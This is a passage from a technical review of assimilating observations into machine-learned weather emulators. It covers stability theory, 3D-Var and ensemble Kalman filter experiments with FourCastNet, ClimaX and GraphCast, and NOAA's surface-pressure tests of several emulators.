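An emulator that is accurate for six hours is therefore good enough for a year of assimilation if the observations are rich enough. The condition on the observations is hard to check, and improving the emulator cannot make it true, because it depends on the real atmosphere and the observing network. Adrian and colleagues did not calculate λ or ε for their experiment, so the theorem explains how the scheme can stay stable but does not predict the spacing at which it will fail.

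*Long-Time Accuracy of Ensemble Kalman Filters for Chaotic and Machine-Learned Dynamical Systems* (Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek, 2024) clarifies what "rich enough" means. It requires a squeezing property, which means that differences in the unobserved part of the state must shrink relative to the total difference between one observation time and the next. Lorenz-63, a chaotic model with three variables, has this property even if only the first variable is observed, as long as the observations are frequent enough. The first variable influences the other two strongly enough to reduce the differences in them.

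Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek used this property to prove a similar result for ensemble Kalman filters with learned models. Their examples include the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but nothing as complicated as a global weather model. The proof assumes at least six ensemble members for every observed value, which would mean 384,000 forecasts for the 64,000 values at 4.5-degree spacing. Smaller ensembles may well work in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

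The same reasoning applies to nudging, a simpler method that continuously pulls the model towards the observations. Li and Sanz-Alonso (2026), in *Continuous Data Assimilation with Learned Surrogate Dynamics*, proved that the error of a nudged learned model falls exponentially until it reaches a floor set by the model's error and the observation noise. Assimilating for longer does not lower that floor, but a better model or better observations can.

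### A year of analyses

With observations spaced 2, 2.5 or 4.5 degrees apart, the error stayed roughly level throughout 2023, and the analyses were clearly more accurate than fields interpolated from the observations. The difference was easiest to see in humidity at 500 hPa, which has sharp edges that interpolation blurs. FourCastNet had learned what such fields usually look like, and it restored much of the missing detail.

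An earlier experiment with another emulator, FengWu, also had stable errors for a year. Adrian and colleagues note that it used 4D-Var on a coarser grid and observed 15 percent of locations. Their own result shows that about one-fiftieth of that share can be enough when the observations are this clean.

The 5-degree run failed at the end of May, beginning at Typhoon Mawar in the western Pacific. On 29 May the analysis had winds of about 50 m/s near the storm's centre, compared with about 30 m/s in ERA5. The strongest winds formed several separate patches rather than the ring around a calm eye found in a real typhoon. FourCastNet predicted ever-higher speeds from this structure, and the nearest observations were too far away to correct them. The measured global error rose sharply about two days later.

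Adrian and colleagues attribute the failure to the sparse data and the simplified covariance, which together make λ large. Mawar's location fits this explanation, because a grid in degrees has its widest gaps, in kilometres, near the equator, and a typhoon's core fits easily inside a gap of 500 km. The fixed B also made no allowance for the storm, whereas a scheme that estimated B afresh in each cycle would at least have assigned larger errors to the area around it.

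The global error had shown little sign of instability during the preceding five months, so 5-degree spacing would have appeared stable in a test that ended in April.

### Forecasts from the analyses

To test forecasts, Adrian and colleagues ran FourCastNet for five days from the 4.5-degree analyses, with no further observations. They repeated the forecasts starting from ERA5 itself, from the interpolated observations, and from climatology, which here means the average for each place over 1979 to 2015.

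Forecasts started from climatology were by far the worst. Those started from the analyses were clearly better than those started from interpolated observations for only about 48 hours, after which the two had similar average errors. One likely reason is that observations 500 km apart are close enough to capture the large weather systems that dominate a forecast after a few days. Interpolation therefore gets those systems roughly right, and the analysis mainly adds finer detail, which loses its value sooner.

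Two of the 1,432 forecasts from the analyses failed. They started at 12:00 and 18:00 UTC on 1 August, while Typhoon Khanun was in the Pacific, and within a day or two they contained impossible values that spread outwards from the storm. Both analyses had winds of about 50 m/s where ERA5 had about 30 m/s, the same fault as in the failed 5-degree run.

Forecasts from the other three starting states stayed stable, as did those from analyses made with observations spaced 2 or 2.5 degrees apart. When Adrian and colleagues moved the observed points slightly, the forecasts for the same two times also became stable. They could not fully explain this behaviour, but it suggests that the outcome depended on whether an observed point happened to lie near the storm.

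When Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet without strong cyclones, it weakened a storm stronger than any in its training data. Near Khanun, FourCastNet instead strengthened a storm that was already exaggerated. Sun and colleagues also started from ERA5 storms with a realistic structure, whereas the simplified covariance could distort a storm's shape as well as its strength.

The theorem does not rule out these failures, because it covers only the analyses, not the forecasts that start from them. In the assimilation run, new observations and the smoothing step, both of which the forecasts lacked, kept the error near Khanun from growing out of control.

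Two failures in 1,432 is about 0.14 percent, which hardly affects an average score. Both happened at a typhoon, though, so the rate for typhoon forecasts must be higher. Before relying on this scheme, a weather centre would need an automatic check on the analysis, such as comparing its peak winds with satellite estimates.

### Forecasts of Typhoon Mawar

Mawar passed just north of Guam on 24 May 2023 with the strength of a Category 4 hurricane and left much of the island without power. It then strengthened to the equivalent of Category 5, and its winds peaked on 26 May. Adrian and colleagues ran seven-and-a-half-day forecasts starting at midnight UTC on 23 May.

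The forecasts started from three states: ERA5, the 4.5-degree analysis and the interpolated 4.5-degree observations. For each state, adding random noise at every grid point produced an ensemble of 50 forecasts. The tracks were scored against best-track data with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole spread of an ensemble with what happened. Lower scores are better, and for a single forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error.

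| Starting state | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | Worst CRPS of the three, but the best early positions | Too weak |
| 3D-Var analysis | Tied for best CRPS, with a narrower spread than from interpolation | Too weak, but close to the forecasts from ERA5 for about two days |
| Interpolated observations | Tied for best CRPS | Too weak, and weakest in the first two days |

The track result is surprising because ERA5 was the "truth" from which the other two starting states came. The 50 forecasts in each ensemble share one storm, one starting time and one emulator, so they amount to a single test, which is too little evidence to conclude that a less accurate start gives a better track. Adrian and colleagues warn that the ranking could change with a different starting time.

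The noise may also have hidden differences between the starting states. Its variance was 0.3 in scaled units, which makes its standard deviation about 55 percent of each variable's standard deviation. In the Hurricane Florence test by Lizerbram and colleagues, track accuracy was already falling with noise of 20 percent. At 55 percent, even the ensemble from ERA5 began with a badly distorted storm.

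FourCastNet moved Mawar along its path too fast in all three ensembles, regardless of the starting state, whereas the HRES forecast had about the right speed. The forecasts from the analysis and from the interpolated observations also placed the storm slightly too far west at first. When an emulator moves a storm too fast, it can get the later position right or wrong partly by luck, depending on where the storm started.

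The intensity results make more sense. Interpolating between points 500 km apart smooths out a typhoon, so forecasts started from the interpolated fields began with winds that were too weak and a central pressure that was too high. The analysis restored part of the missing intensity because FourCastNet had carried the storm forward from earlier cycles. After about two days, the ensembles largely overlapped.

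Every forecast, including the one from HRES, underestimated Mawar's strength. ERA5 also makes intense cyclones too weak, as the Guangdong comparison showed. Both FourCastNet's training data and the observations in this experiment came from ERA5, so assimilating those observations could not give the model Mawar's true strength.

### How thinned ERA5 data differ from real observations

Real instruments would make the task harder because their locations are irregular and some of their measurements are indirect. Here the observation operator H only picked values out of a regular grid, and Adrian and colleagues leave both problems for future work.

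Real errors are also larger, and they include biases. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a gain of 0.5, every observation is too high by 0.1 and the emulator's error has the same sign. Each cycle then turns e into 0.6e + 0.1, and the error settles at 0.25 instead of 0.125. Assimilating for longer would not remove this error. Operational centres correct for such biases, but this experiment did not need to.

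The observations also suited the emulator unusually well because they came from ERA5, on which FourCastNet had trained. The mismatch that affected emulators at KMA, JMA and NOAA therefore could not arise. The scores used ERA5 as well, so a good score shows that the scheme can reconstruct ERA5 from a small part of its data. Making ERA5 still required assimilating real observations with a physics-based model.

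The test was harder than operational practice in one respect, because ECMWF's error estimates change with the weather and link different variables, while the B in this experiment did neither. A better scheme might work with worse observations, so the 4.5-degree limit is weak evidence of how many real observations an emulator needs. Finding that number requires a test with real measurements, such as the one in *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024).

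The set-up is much closer to another use that Adrian and colleagues suggest. A centre could run its physics-based model on a coarse grid, which takes little computing power, and assimilate the output into an emulator with a fine grid. Much like the thinned ERA5 data, the coarse forecast would supply regular, direct values of the right variables and would keep the emulator from drifting.

### Better estimates of the errors

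Dinenis, Rao and Anitescu (2025), in *Weakly-constrained 4D Var for downscaling with uncertainty using data-driven surrogate models*, explored a similar use with a more elaborate scheme. They also combined FourCastNet with thinned ERA5 data, at 2-degree spacing and with the same small noise, and reconstructed three days of Hurricane Michael in October 2018. Ordinary 4D-Var assumes that the forecast model is perfect within the time window. Their weak-constraint version allows the state to depart from the forecast at each step, and adds a penalty for doing so:

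½ Σ (xᵢ − f(xᵢ₋₁))ᵀ Q⁻¹ (xᵢ − f(xᵢ₋₁)).

Here f is FourCastNet and Q describes its errors. To estimate Q, Dinenis and colleagues compared 100 six-hour forecasts with ERA5. The typical error ranged from 0.01 to 0.25 standard deviations, depending on the variable. These errors support the theorem's assumption that FourCastNet is accurate over a single cycle, at least on average. But the theorem needs its limit to hold for every state, including those with a typhoon.

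The reconstruction followed Michael's track more closely than a 100-member ensemble Kalman filter did. It also inferred a peak wind stronger than any at the observed points, though weaker than in ERA5. It had an advantage over the filter partly because 4D-Var fits all the observations in the window together, so its estimate for the first day draws on data from the third. The Kalman filter used only the observations available up to each moment, as a live forecasting system must.

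Another way to improve the scheme is to learn B instead of fixing it by hand. In *Auto-differentiable data assimilation*, Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett (2026) run 3D-Var over a series of noisy, partial observations, measure how well the results fit those observations, and use automatic differentiation to adjust B and the forecast model together. The method does not need the true states. Because it learns B rather than the gain, it still works when the observed points change between cycles, as they do with satellites. They have tested it on much smaller systems, including a two-layer model of large-scale atmospheric flow, but not yet on FourCastNet or on a storm like Mawar.

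## ClimaX with an ensemble Kalman filter

The FourCastNet experiment used a fixed background error covariance B. An ensemble Kalman filter re-estimates B in each cycle from parallel forecasts. Kotsuki and colleagues were the first to run such a filter successfully with a global AI model of the atmosphere, ClimaX. Their main aim was to diagnose the model. The filter works well only if the differences between forecasts resemble real forecast errors, so the settings it needs to work well are evidence of how realistic those differences are.

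They used the local ensemble transform Kalman filter (LETKF), a version of the ensemble Kalman filter that the German and Japanese weather services also use. Hunt, Kostelich and Szunyogh designed it to handle large models and many observations quickly (*Efficient Data Assimilation for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, 2006).

### How the filter works

Each six-hour cycle has six steps:

1. **Forecast.** ClimaX makes 20 six-hour forecasts from 20 different starting states.
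2. **Spread.** The filter averages the forecasts and subtracts the average from each one. The 20 differences are the columns of δX, from which the formula in the first section estimates B.
3. **Predicted observations.** The observation operator computes what the instruments would read in each forecast. The differences between these readings and their average, ȳ, are the columns of Y.
4. **Local selection.** For each grid point, the filter picks out the observations nearby.
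5. **Weights.** It calculates how much of each column of δX to add to the average at that point.
6. **Update.** It adds the weighted columns to the average and shrinks the differences between members, because the observations have reduced the uncertainty. The 20 new states start the next forecasts.

The weights in the fifth step are

w = P̃ Yᵀ R⁻¹ (y − ȳ), with P̃ = [((m − 1)/β) I + Yᵀ R⁻¹ Y]⁻¹,

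where m is the number of forecasts, I is the identity matrix and β is an inflation factor, explained below. With a linear observation operator, the result is the same as from the gain formula with the ensemble's estimate of B. The advantage is size. The ClimaX state in this experiment has about 78,000 values, so B would have about six billion entries, but P̃ is only a 20 by 20 matrix. The calculation at each grid point is also independent of the others, so a computer can do many at once.

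### Ignoring distant observations

With only 20 forecasts, unrelated errors in two distant places will typically show a correlation of about 0.23, positive or negative, by chance. Without a limit on how far away an observation can affect the analysis, a balloon measurement over Japan would therefore change the analysis over Brazil at random. A second problem, as Hunt and colleagues explain, is that 20 forecasts contain at most 19 independent patterns of difference, so a single global update could correct only errors that match some combination of them. Separate local updates can combine the patterns differently in each region.

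Localization deals with both problems by reducing the influence of distant observations. Kotsuki and colleagues gave an observation at horizontal distance d the weight

exp(−½ (d/L)²),

and ignored it altogether beyond about 3.7 L. The filter divides the observation's error variance by this weight, so a distant observation counts as a less accurate one. The scale L has to be chosen by trial. If it is too small, the filter wastes useful information, and if it is too large, chance correlations damage the analysis.

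### Widening a spread that is too small

In the thermometer example from the first section, a background variance of 4 and an observation variance of 1 gave a gain of 0.8 and an analysis of 21.6 degrees. If the 20 forecasts lie too close together and have a variance of only 0.8 instead of 4, the gain falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1) = 0.44, and the analysis is 20.9 degrees. The filter computes an error variance of 0.44 for this analysis, but the true error variance is 1.43, which is higher than the thermometer's own variance of 1.

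The fault can build up from cycle to cycle. If the differences between members did not grow during the next forecasts, the gain would drop to 0.31, then 0.24, then 0.19. Eventually the filter would give the observations almost no weight and the analysis would drift away from the real atmosphere, a problem known as filter divergence.

Inflation counters this by artificially widening the spread. Multiplying the ensemble variance of 0.8 by 5 restores the variance to 4 and the gain to 0.8. Kotsuki and colleagues' filter estimated this factor, β, separately for each place from the departures, which are the differences between observations and background. In the example, the departures should have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Subtracting the observation variance and dividing by the ensemble variance gives the required factor, (5 − 1) / 0.8 = 5.

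However, inflation enlarges every covariance by the same factor, so it cannot correct one that has the wrong sign or extends in the wrong direction.

### A year of simulated balloon soundings

Kotsuki and colleagues used ClimaX on its coarsest grid, 64 by 32 points spaced 5.625 degrees apart, with seven pressure levels between 925 and 50 hPa. The default version predicted only five variables, too few to use as input for its next step. They changed it to predict wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential at every level, plus three surface variables, and retrained the whole network on data for 2006 to 2015. The retraining took about four hours on four graphics processors.

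The observations were values from WeatherBench, a standard data set of ERA5 fields on coarser grids, with random errors added. They included wind and temperature at all seven levels, humidity at the lowest four, and surface pressure, at a network of points resembling the real balloon stations. The typical error was 1 m/s for wind, 1 degree for temperature and 1 hPa for pressure. As in the FourCastNet experiment, each observation corresponded directly to a grid value, but here the stations were unevenly spread, with large gaps over the oceans.

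The cycle began on 1 January 2017, and the training data did not include that year. The 20 ensemble members started from WeatherBench fields from early January 2006, so they contained no information about the weather on the start date beyond what is typical for the season.

Without assimilation, ClimaX could not simulate the year. In a run from the true state on 1 January to May, its temperatures gradually departed from WeatherBench and became unrealistically low over the Pacific. With assimilation and a suitable localization scale, it stayed near the real atmosphere until the end of December. This fits Adrian and colleagues' theorem that accuracy over one assimilation cycle can be enough if the observations are good enough.

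The outcome depended on the localization scale. Neighbouring grid points along the equator are about 625 km apart, which gives the weights in this table:

| Scale L | Weight one grid point away | Weight two grid points away | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 29% | 1% | Errors fell all year but stayed higher than at 500 to 700 km |
| 500 km | 46% | 4% | Stable |
| 600 km | 58% | 11% | Stable, with the lowest errors for most variables |
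| 700 km | 67% | 20% | Stable, but some analyses slightly worse than their backgrounds |
| 800 km | 74% | 29% | Diverged after September |

The best scale was therefore about one grid spacing. The ensemble's covariances were accurate enough to correct adjacent grid points, but not points much farther away.

The ensemble covariances did carry real information. No station observed geopotential above the surface, yet its errors fell as the cycle went on, because the filter estimated from the ensemble spread how geopotential varies with temperature and wind. Geopotential and surface pressure improved most consistently in the Southern Hemisphere, including at points without a station. The background is poor where observations are sparse, so even a rough covariance can help there.

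Winds did not benefit in the same way, although the stations measured them directly. Averaged over the globe, the wind analysis was no better than the background, and sometimes slightly worse. In maps of the results at 500 km, the wind at 850 hPa generally improved at the stations but deteriorated at some of the surrounding points, for example in the Arctic and along the coasts of the United States and Japan. This suggests that the observations were sound but the ensemble spread their corrections to neighbouring points wrongly.

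### Weak error growth or a poor forecast model

The filter needed inflation factors above 5, compared with about 2 at most in an earlier global system with a physics-based model. Kotsuki and colleagues conclude that small differences grow too slowly in ClimaX. Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024) also found flaws in how small differences develop in other emulators.

An anonymous referee disputed this in the open review of the draft, *Ensemble data assimilation to diagnose AI-based weather prediction model* (2024). The referee argued that ClimaX might simply make larger forecast errors, which the inflation compensates for. The published paper includes this as a further possibility. The method cannot separate the two causes, because it estimates β from departures that include every kind of forecast error.

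The results at 700 km are better evidence of weak error growth. Some analyses there were slightly less accurate than their backgrounds, yet the cycle remained stable, so ClimaX must have damped some of the errors that the updates introduced. In the real atmosphere, errors also grow during the forecast, so such a cycle would soon fail.

The referee also questioned the comparison of localization scales. Kotsuki and colleagues had written that the 600 km used for ClimaX was much shorter than the 900 km that suited SPEEDY, a simple physics-based model, with 20 members. The referee cited a similar SPEEDY experiment that found 700 km. The final version gives a range of 700 to 900 km for SPEEDY, which makes the difference from ClimaX much less striking.

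### Two years of real observations

Takeshima, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation*, repeated the experiment with real measurements from the archive of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. They ran ClimaX on the same coarse grid for 2016 and 2017, again with 20 members and a horizontal localization scale of 600 km. These were the main changes:

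| | Kotsuki and colleagues | Takeshima and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Simulated balloon soundings | Balloons, aircraft, ships, surface stations and winds derived from satellites |
| Location of observations | At grid points | Anywhere, so the operator interpolates |
| Length | One year | Two years |
| Surface pressure | Calculated from geopotential | Predicted by ClimaX |
| Vertical localization scale (log pressure) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
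| Inflation | Factor estimated for each place | Relaxation towards the background ensemble |

The satellite winds come from tracking clouds and from radar measurements of the sea surface. The system used no radiances, which supply most of the data in an operational analysis. Land stations contributed only pressure, because wind, temperature and humidity near the ground vary too much from place to place. The system used reports from within 30 minutes of each analysis time and thinned them where they were dense to spread them more evenly.

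Real observations are harder to use than simulated ones, even when the instruments are perfect. A balloon measures the air at one place, while a ClimaX value represents an area hundreds of kilometres across, so the two can differ by several degrees without either being wrong. The simulated experiment did not have this difference because each observation came from the grid value itself.

### The choice of inflation method

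Takeshima and colleagues tested two ways of restoring the spread that each update removes. In relaxation to prior perturbations (RTPP), each member's difference from the average becomes a blend of its values before and after the update:

δx_a ← (1 − α) δx_a + α δx_b.

Relaxation to prior spread (RTPS) instead keeps the updated differences and multiplies them at each point, so that their standard deviation becomes

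σ_a ← (1 − α) σ_a + α σ_b.

Suppose one member is 2 degrees above the ensemble average in one town and 1 degree above it in another. The update changes these differences to +0.9 and −0.2. With α = 0.9, RTPP gives +1.89 and +0.88, close to the differences ClimaX predicted. RTPS can enlarge the −0.2 but cannot make it positive, so the next forecast starts with the pattern from the update.

RTPP kept the system stable for both years. Its results varied little with α, and the best value was 0.90, compared with about 0.76 to 0.80 in physics-based systems. RTPS was less reliable. With α = 1.3, the error jumped around February 2016 and again from June, and it rose after April 2017 with every setting. Even the best setting, 1.20, is above 1, which means the ensemble had more spread after each update than before it.

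The opposite is usually true of physics-based systems. Takeshima and colleagues attribute the difference to balance, the relationship between wind, pressure and temperature that large weather systems maintain. An update can disturb this balance. The equations in a physics-based model restore it as the model runs, but ClimaX has no such equations and has learned only from balanced ERA5 states. RTPP reduces the problem by keeping most of the forecast pattern. The early jumps in error support this explanation, since the spread had not fallen markedly beforehand.

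RTPP does not work best with every emulator. In *Ensemble-Based Covariance Inflation in Cycling Data Assimilation With AI Weather Models*, Huang, Lei and Tan (2026) compared inflation methods using the FengWu emulator and real balloon data. RTPS gave the lowest errors for temperature, humidity and wind. For geopotential, the best method was additive inflation, which adds new perturbations instead of rescaling the old ones. Combining RTPS with additive inflation reduced the overall error measure by 11.8 percent compared with RTPS alone. A centre would therefore have to retune the inflation whenever it changed its emulator.

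### Errors and five-day forecasts

The two-year run's errors, measured against WeatherBench, were generally larger where there were fewer observations. The correlation between error and number of observations was −0.45 for the west–east wind at 700 hPa, −0.31 for temperature at 500 hPa and only −0.15 for surface pressure. Temperature errors were largest over the far south, where there are very few observations. Surface pressure errors were large over much of Russia and northern Canada despite dense observations there, probably because the model's smoothed terrain differs in height from the real ground.

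Takeshima and colleagues also ran five-day ensemble forecasts from all 124 analyses of January 2017. The error grew faster than the spread, so the ensemble became more overconfident with lead time. The choice of inflation made little difference to the accuracy of these forecasts, according to a conference abstract by Takeshima, Shiraishi and colleagues, *ClimaX-LETKF* (2025). However, RTPP produced a larger and more realistic spread, while with RTPS the spread shrank during the first six hours. Doubling the ensemble to 40 members did not help, and it left the spread further short of the error in the assimilation cycle.

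Once running, this system needs no physics-based model, unlike the emulators at ECMWF and NOAA. It still needs data assimilation every six hours, and its training data came from a physics-based reanalysis. Takeshima and colleagues did not run the same filter with a physics-based model, so their experiment does not show how much less accurate the system is with ClimaX.

### The same test with GraphCast

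Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with GraphCast on a one-degree grid in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*. In their system, a 20-member ensemble estimated B, and a variational scheme used B to make the main analysis. After each cycle, they shifted the ensemble so that its average matched the main analysis. The physics-based model MPAS always made the forecast for the main analysis, while either MPAS or GraphCast ran the ensemble, so any difference in the results came from the ensemble.

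They ran both versions for a month in spring 2018 with real observations, including microwave radiances. GraphCast maintained about the same spread as MPAS, and the same inflation settings worked best for both. Through most of the atmosphere, GraphCast's ensemble produced slightly more accurate six-hour forecasts, measured against GFS analyses. Its forecasts were worse near the top of the model, partly because GraphCast's highest level is at 50 hPa and the team had to extrapolate above it.

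Emulators therefore do not always need heavy inflation. Some of the inflation ClimaX needed may have compensated for errors in its average forecast, as the referee suspected, whereas MPAS supplied that forecast in the GraphCast test. But GraphCast is also a better emulator and runs on a much finer grid, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. Toedtli and colleagues caution that the quality of the average forecast often matters more than the covariances, so using GraphCast only for the ensemble may have helped. They have not yet tested GraphCast for both the ensemble and the average forecast.

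### What the coarse grid rules out

Neither ClimaX experiment can show whether an ensemble filter improves forecasts of extremes, because the grid points are 625 km apart and a whole typhoon may fall between two of them. Even the steering flow is poorly resolved, because the circle Li and colleagues used to calculate it contains only about eight of these points.

ClimaX has only one or two grid points across a typical atmospheric river. If a river 400 km wide with an IVT of 600 lies inside a 625 km cell where the IVT is otherwise 100, the cell's average is 420. The average doesn't show the river's edges, and moving the river 100 km within the cell does not change the model's state.

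More observations would not solve this, and the filter might reject the most valuable ones. Takeshima and colleagues discarded any observation that differed from the background by more than ten times the observation's error. For a wind report with an error of 2 m/s, the limit is 20 m/s. If an aircraft measured 50 m/s near the centre of a typhoon and the background for that cell was 15 m/s, this rule would discard a correct measurement. A looser limit would keep the measurement, but the filter would then apply a very local wind to an area the size of France.

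## NOAA's surface pressure test of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other emulators

The ensemble filters built around ClimaX received direct measurements of wind and temperature from balloons and aircraft. Scientists at NOAA's Physical Sciences Laboratory tested several better-known emulators on a harder task in *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, a preprint from December 2024. They assimilated only real surface pressure readings, so the filter had to infer winds, temperatures and humidity throughout the atmosphere from them.

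A physics-based model can pass this test. Surface pressure reflects the weight of all the air above, and outside the tropics large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, so a pressure map contains a lot of information about the circulation. Researchers use this to reconstruct the weather of past centuries, and have shown that assimilating pressure readings alone into a modern model can give an analysis about as accurate as a modern three- or four-day forecast.

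### How a pressure reading corrects the upper air

The filter takes the readings one at a time. Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Assimilating real observations with ML-based models*, a set of conference slides, divide each update into two steps. First, the pressure at the station changes by

Δy = K (y − ȳ), with K = var(y_b) / (var(y_b) + R).

Here y is the reading, y_b stands for the pressures that the ensemble members predict at the station, ȳ is their average and R is the error variance of the reading. Every other quantity x then changes by

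Δx = [cov(x, y_b) / var(y_b)] Δy.

The fraction in brackets is the slope of a straight line through the ensemble members, with pressure on one axis and x on the other.

Suppose the predicted pressures have a variance of 4 hPa² and the reading has an error variance of 1 hPa², so K is 0.8. If the reading is 5 hPa below the average forecast, the filter lowers the pressure by 4 hPa. Suppose also that the members' 500 hPa heights have a standard deviation of 20 m. If the correlation between height and pressure is 0.9, the slope is 0.9 × 20 / 2 = 9 m per hPa, and the filter lowers the height by 36 m. If the correlation is only 0.2, the slope is 2 m per hPa, and the filter lowers the height by 8 m. The pressure correction is 4 hPa either way, so an ensemble can fit the pressure readings well while the upper air hardly improves.

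### Three emulators and two hybrids

Slivinski and colleagues used 80 ensemble members and assimilated pressure readings every six hours, starting on 29 August 2021. They planned to run each model for two months. All the ensembles started from NOAA's operational ensemble, interpolated to each model's grid. The step that updated the ensembles with the readings used no machine learning.

The physics-based benchmark was a coarse version of the Unified Forecast System (UFS), which NOAA uses at higher resolution for its operational ensemble. Two of the other models were versions of Google's NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations of large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes. One version was deterministic, and the other was stochastic, meaning that it adds random variations to each forecast. SFNO, the third pure emulator, is the design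 used in the second version of FourCastNet.

| Model | Type | Grid spacing | Levels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFS | Physics-based | about 1° | 127 | Stable |
| NeuralGCM, stochastic | Hybrid | 1.4° | 32 | Stable, but less accurate than the UFS |
| NeuralGCM, deterministic | Hybrid | 0.7° | 32 | Failed within two weeks |
| SFNO | Emulator | 0.25° | 13 | Failed within four weeks |
| GraphCast | Emulator | 0.25° | 13 | Failed before 10 September |
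| Pangu-Weather | Emulator | 0.25° | 13 | Failed within four weeks |

Deterministic NeuralGCM tends to break down in forecasts longer than about a week, as its developers already knew, and GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are also unstable in long runs. SFNO can run on its own output for up to a year, but it failed within four weeks after the filter began correcting it, so the corrections must have contributed to its failure.

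The stochastic NeuralGCM's error in the height of the 500 hPa surface was about 20 percent larger than the UFS's according to the preprint's results section, but 30 to 40 percent larger according to its conclusion. The safest reading is a range of 20 to 40 percent. NeuralGCM's coarser grid may explain part of its larger error.

Slivinski and colleagues report that the fit to the pressure readings stayed good until the emulators broke down, and that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather fitted the readings slightly better than the UFS did. Pressure remained realistic at the stations while the unobserved fields became unphysical, so the failures could not be predicted from the fit. A weather centre that monitored only the differences between its forecasts and observations from a sparse network could miss the same fault.

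### Small-scale noise and fading correlations

The emulators' corrections became increasingly noisy between neighboring grid points. The energy of the wind at small scales also rose from cycle to cycle in GraphCast and SFNO, but not in Pangu-Weather. Deterministic NeuralGCM failed differently. It developed waves that started in the tropics, which are a familiar sign of numerical instability in models that solve equations.

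To find out whether noise was the whole problem, the NOAA team smoothed GraphCast's corrections before adding them. The filter reduces features with a wavelength of about 500 km to roughly 37 percent of their original size and removes nearly all of the finest detail. GraphCast then ran for more than 60 days, but its errors at 500 hPa were still growing and were as large as those of a forecast that always predicts the model's average weather. They were more than twice the UFS's errors, according to both the preprint and the slides, though another passage in the preprint puts them at nearly three times.

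Smoothing therefore removed the instability but not the inaccuracy. Slivinski and colleagues found that the likely cause was a weakening correlation between surface pressure and the height of the 500 hPa surface. The correlation stayed close to 1 at most places in the UFS and stochastic NeuralGCM, but it weakened during the cycle in the three emulators. In GraphCast, even with smoothed corrections, it soon became too weak for the readings to correct much besides the pressure, as in the example with a correlation of 0.2.

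To see how the models handle a single correction, the team made two copies of the ensemble, assimilated one pressure reading from the North Pacific into one copy, and compared the two forecasts six hours later. In the UFS, the correction sent out a gravity wave, a ripple in the air that carries away the mismatch between pressure and wind that a correction usually leaves. The wave was weak in SFNO and absent in GraphCast.

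Near the observation, the response had a similar horizontal pattern in all three models, but in GraphCast and SFNO it was too strong and reached too high. A pressure reading at sea level would therefore change the upper air by the wrong amount, and the next cycle would add another correction to that error. Takeshima and colleagues suspected a similar loss of balance in ClimaX.

The choice of inflation method probably does not explain the failures. The preprint mentions relaxation to prior spread, which was less reliable with ClimaX than relaxation to prior perturbations, but according to the slides the team also used the latter for emulators such as GraphCast. The starting ensemble may have contributed. It came from the UFS, so the UFS began from its own states, while the emulators began from states unlike the ERA5 data they were trained on.

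### Weak growth of tiny differences

Slivinski and colleagues at NOAA linked these results to *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023), which found that very small differences between starting states grow far too slowly in Pangu-Weather. The NOAA team suggests that the energy each correction adds at small scales never moves to larger scales, so it accumulates until the emulator fails.

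*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) is a larger study that covers six AI models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that generates many possible forecasts. It compares them with ICON, a German physics-based weather model, run on grids from 80 km down to 2.5 km. Each model made five forecasts from 26 June 2021, with starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in ECMWF's analysis.

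In the highest-resolution version of ICON, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly in areas of rain and thunderstorms. The wind differences therefore grew about 300-fold, to roughly a third of normal analysis uncertainty. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed none of this rapid growth. GraphCast showed some, but the differences looked like evenly scattered noise and weren't closely linked to rain. Rounding errors caused the rapid growth in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, since it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the same networks on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

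This finding explains less of NOAA's result than it appears to, because ICON's extra-fast growth begins only when the differences are below about 10 percent of today's analysis uncertainty. An ensemble that receives only surface pressure is much more uncertain than that. Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather broadly agreed with physics-based models for differences as large as those in operational analyses.

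In ICON, more than half of the early growth in the differences came from the divergent wind, the part of the flow that spreads out from or converges on a point, as in gravity waves and above thunderstorms. In the AI models free of numerical noise, the share was only 30 to 40 percent. This is consistent with the absence of a gravity wave in GraphCast's forecast, and it suggests that emulators are poor at adjusting wind to a sudden change in pressure even when the overall error grows at a realistic rate.

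Researchers disagree about why emulators behave this way. Selz and Craig blame the training data and the training objective. Every analysis contains errors much larger than the tiny differences between starting states in their test, and a network that minimises squared error learns to predict an average over those errors, so similar starting states give similar forecasts. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found the same weakness in emulators of a simple climate model. The training data for these emulators involved no assimilation, so they contained no analysis errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues attribute the weakness to coarse training data, which omit the small, fast motions through which errors grow.

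Their best evidence from a weather emulator is a comparison of Pangu-Weather's four networks, which have different time steps. With the 24-hour network, tiny differences grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With the 1-hour network, the differences grew quickly, starting at small scales and spreading to larger ones, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that growth was unrealistic, since the 1-hour network produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

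NOAA's team proposed training emulators specifically for forecasts of six hours or less, while keeping them stable over long runs. A shorter time step might make error growth in such an emulator more realistic. Its poor nine-day forecasts would not matter for assimilation, because the background only has to cover six hours. But the filter would feed the emulator's errors into every later cycle, so the same emulator would have to be accurate, stable and realistic in its response to corrections.

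### Gradients for 4D-Var

4D-Var needs the forecast model's derivatives, because it searches for the best starting state x by following the gradient of the penalty function J:

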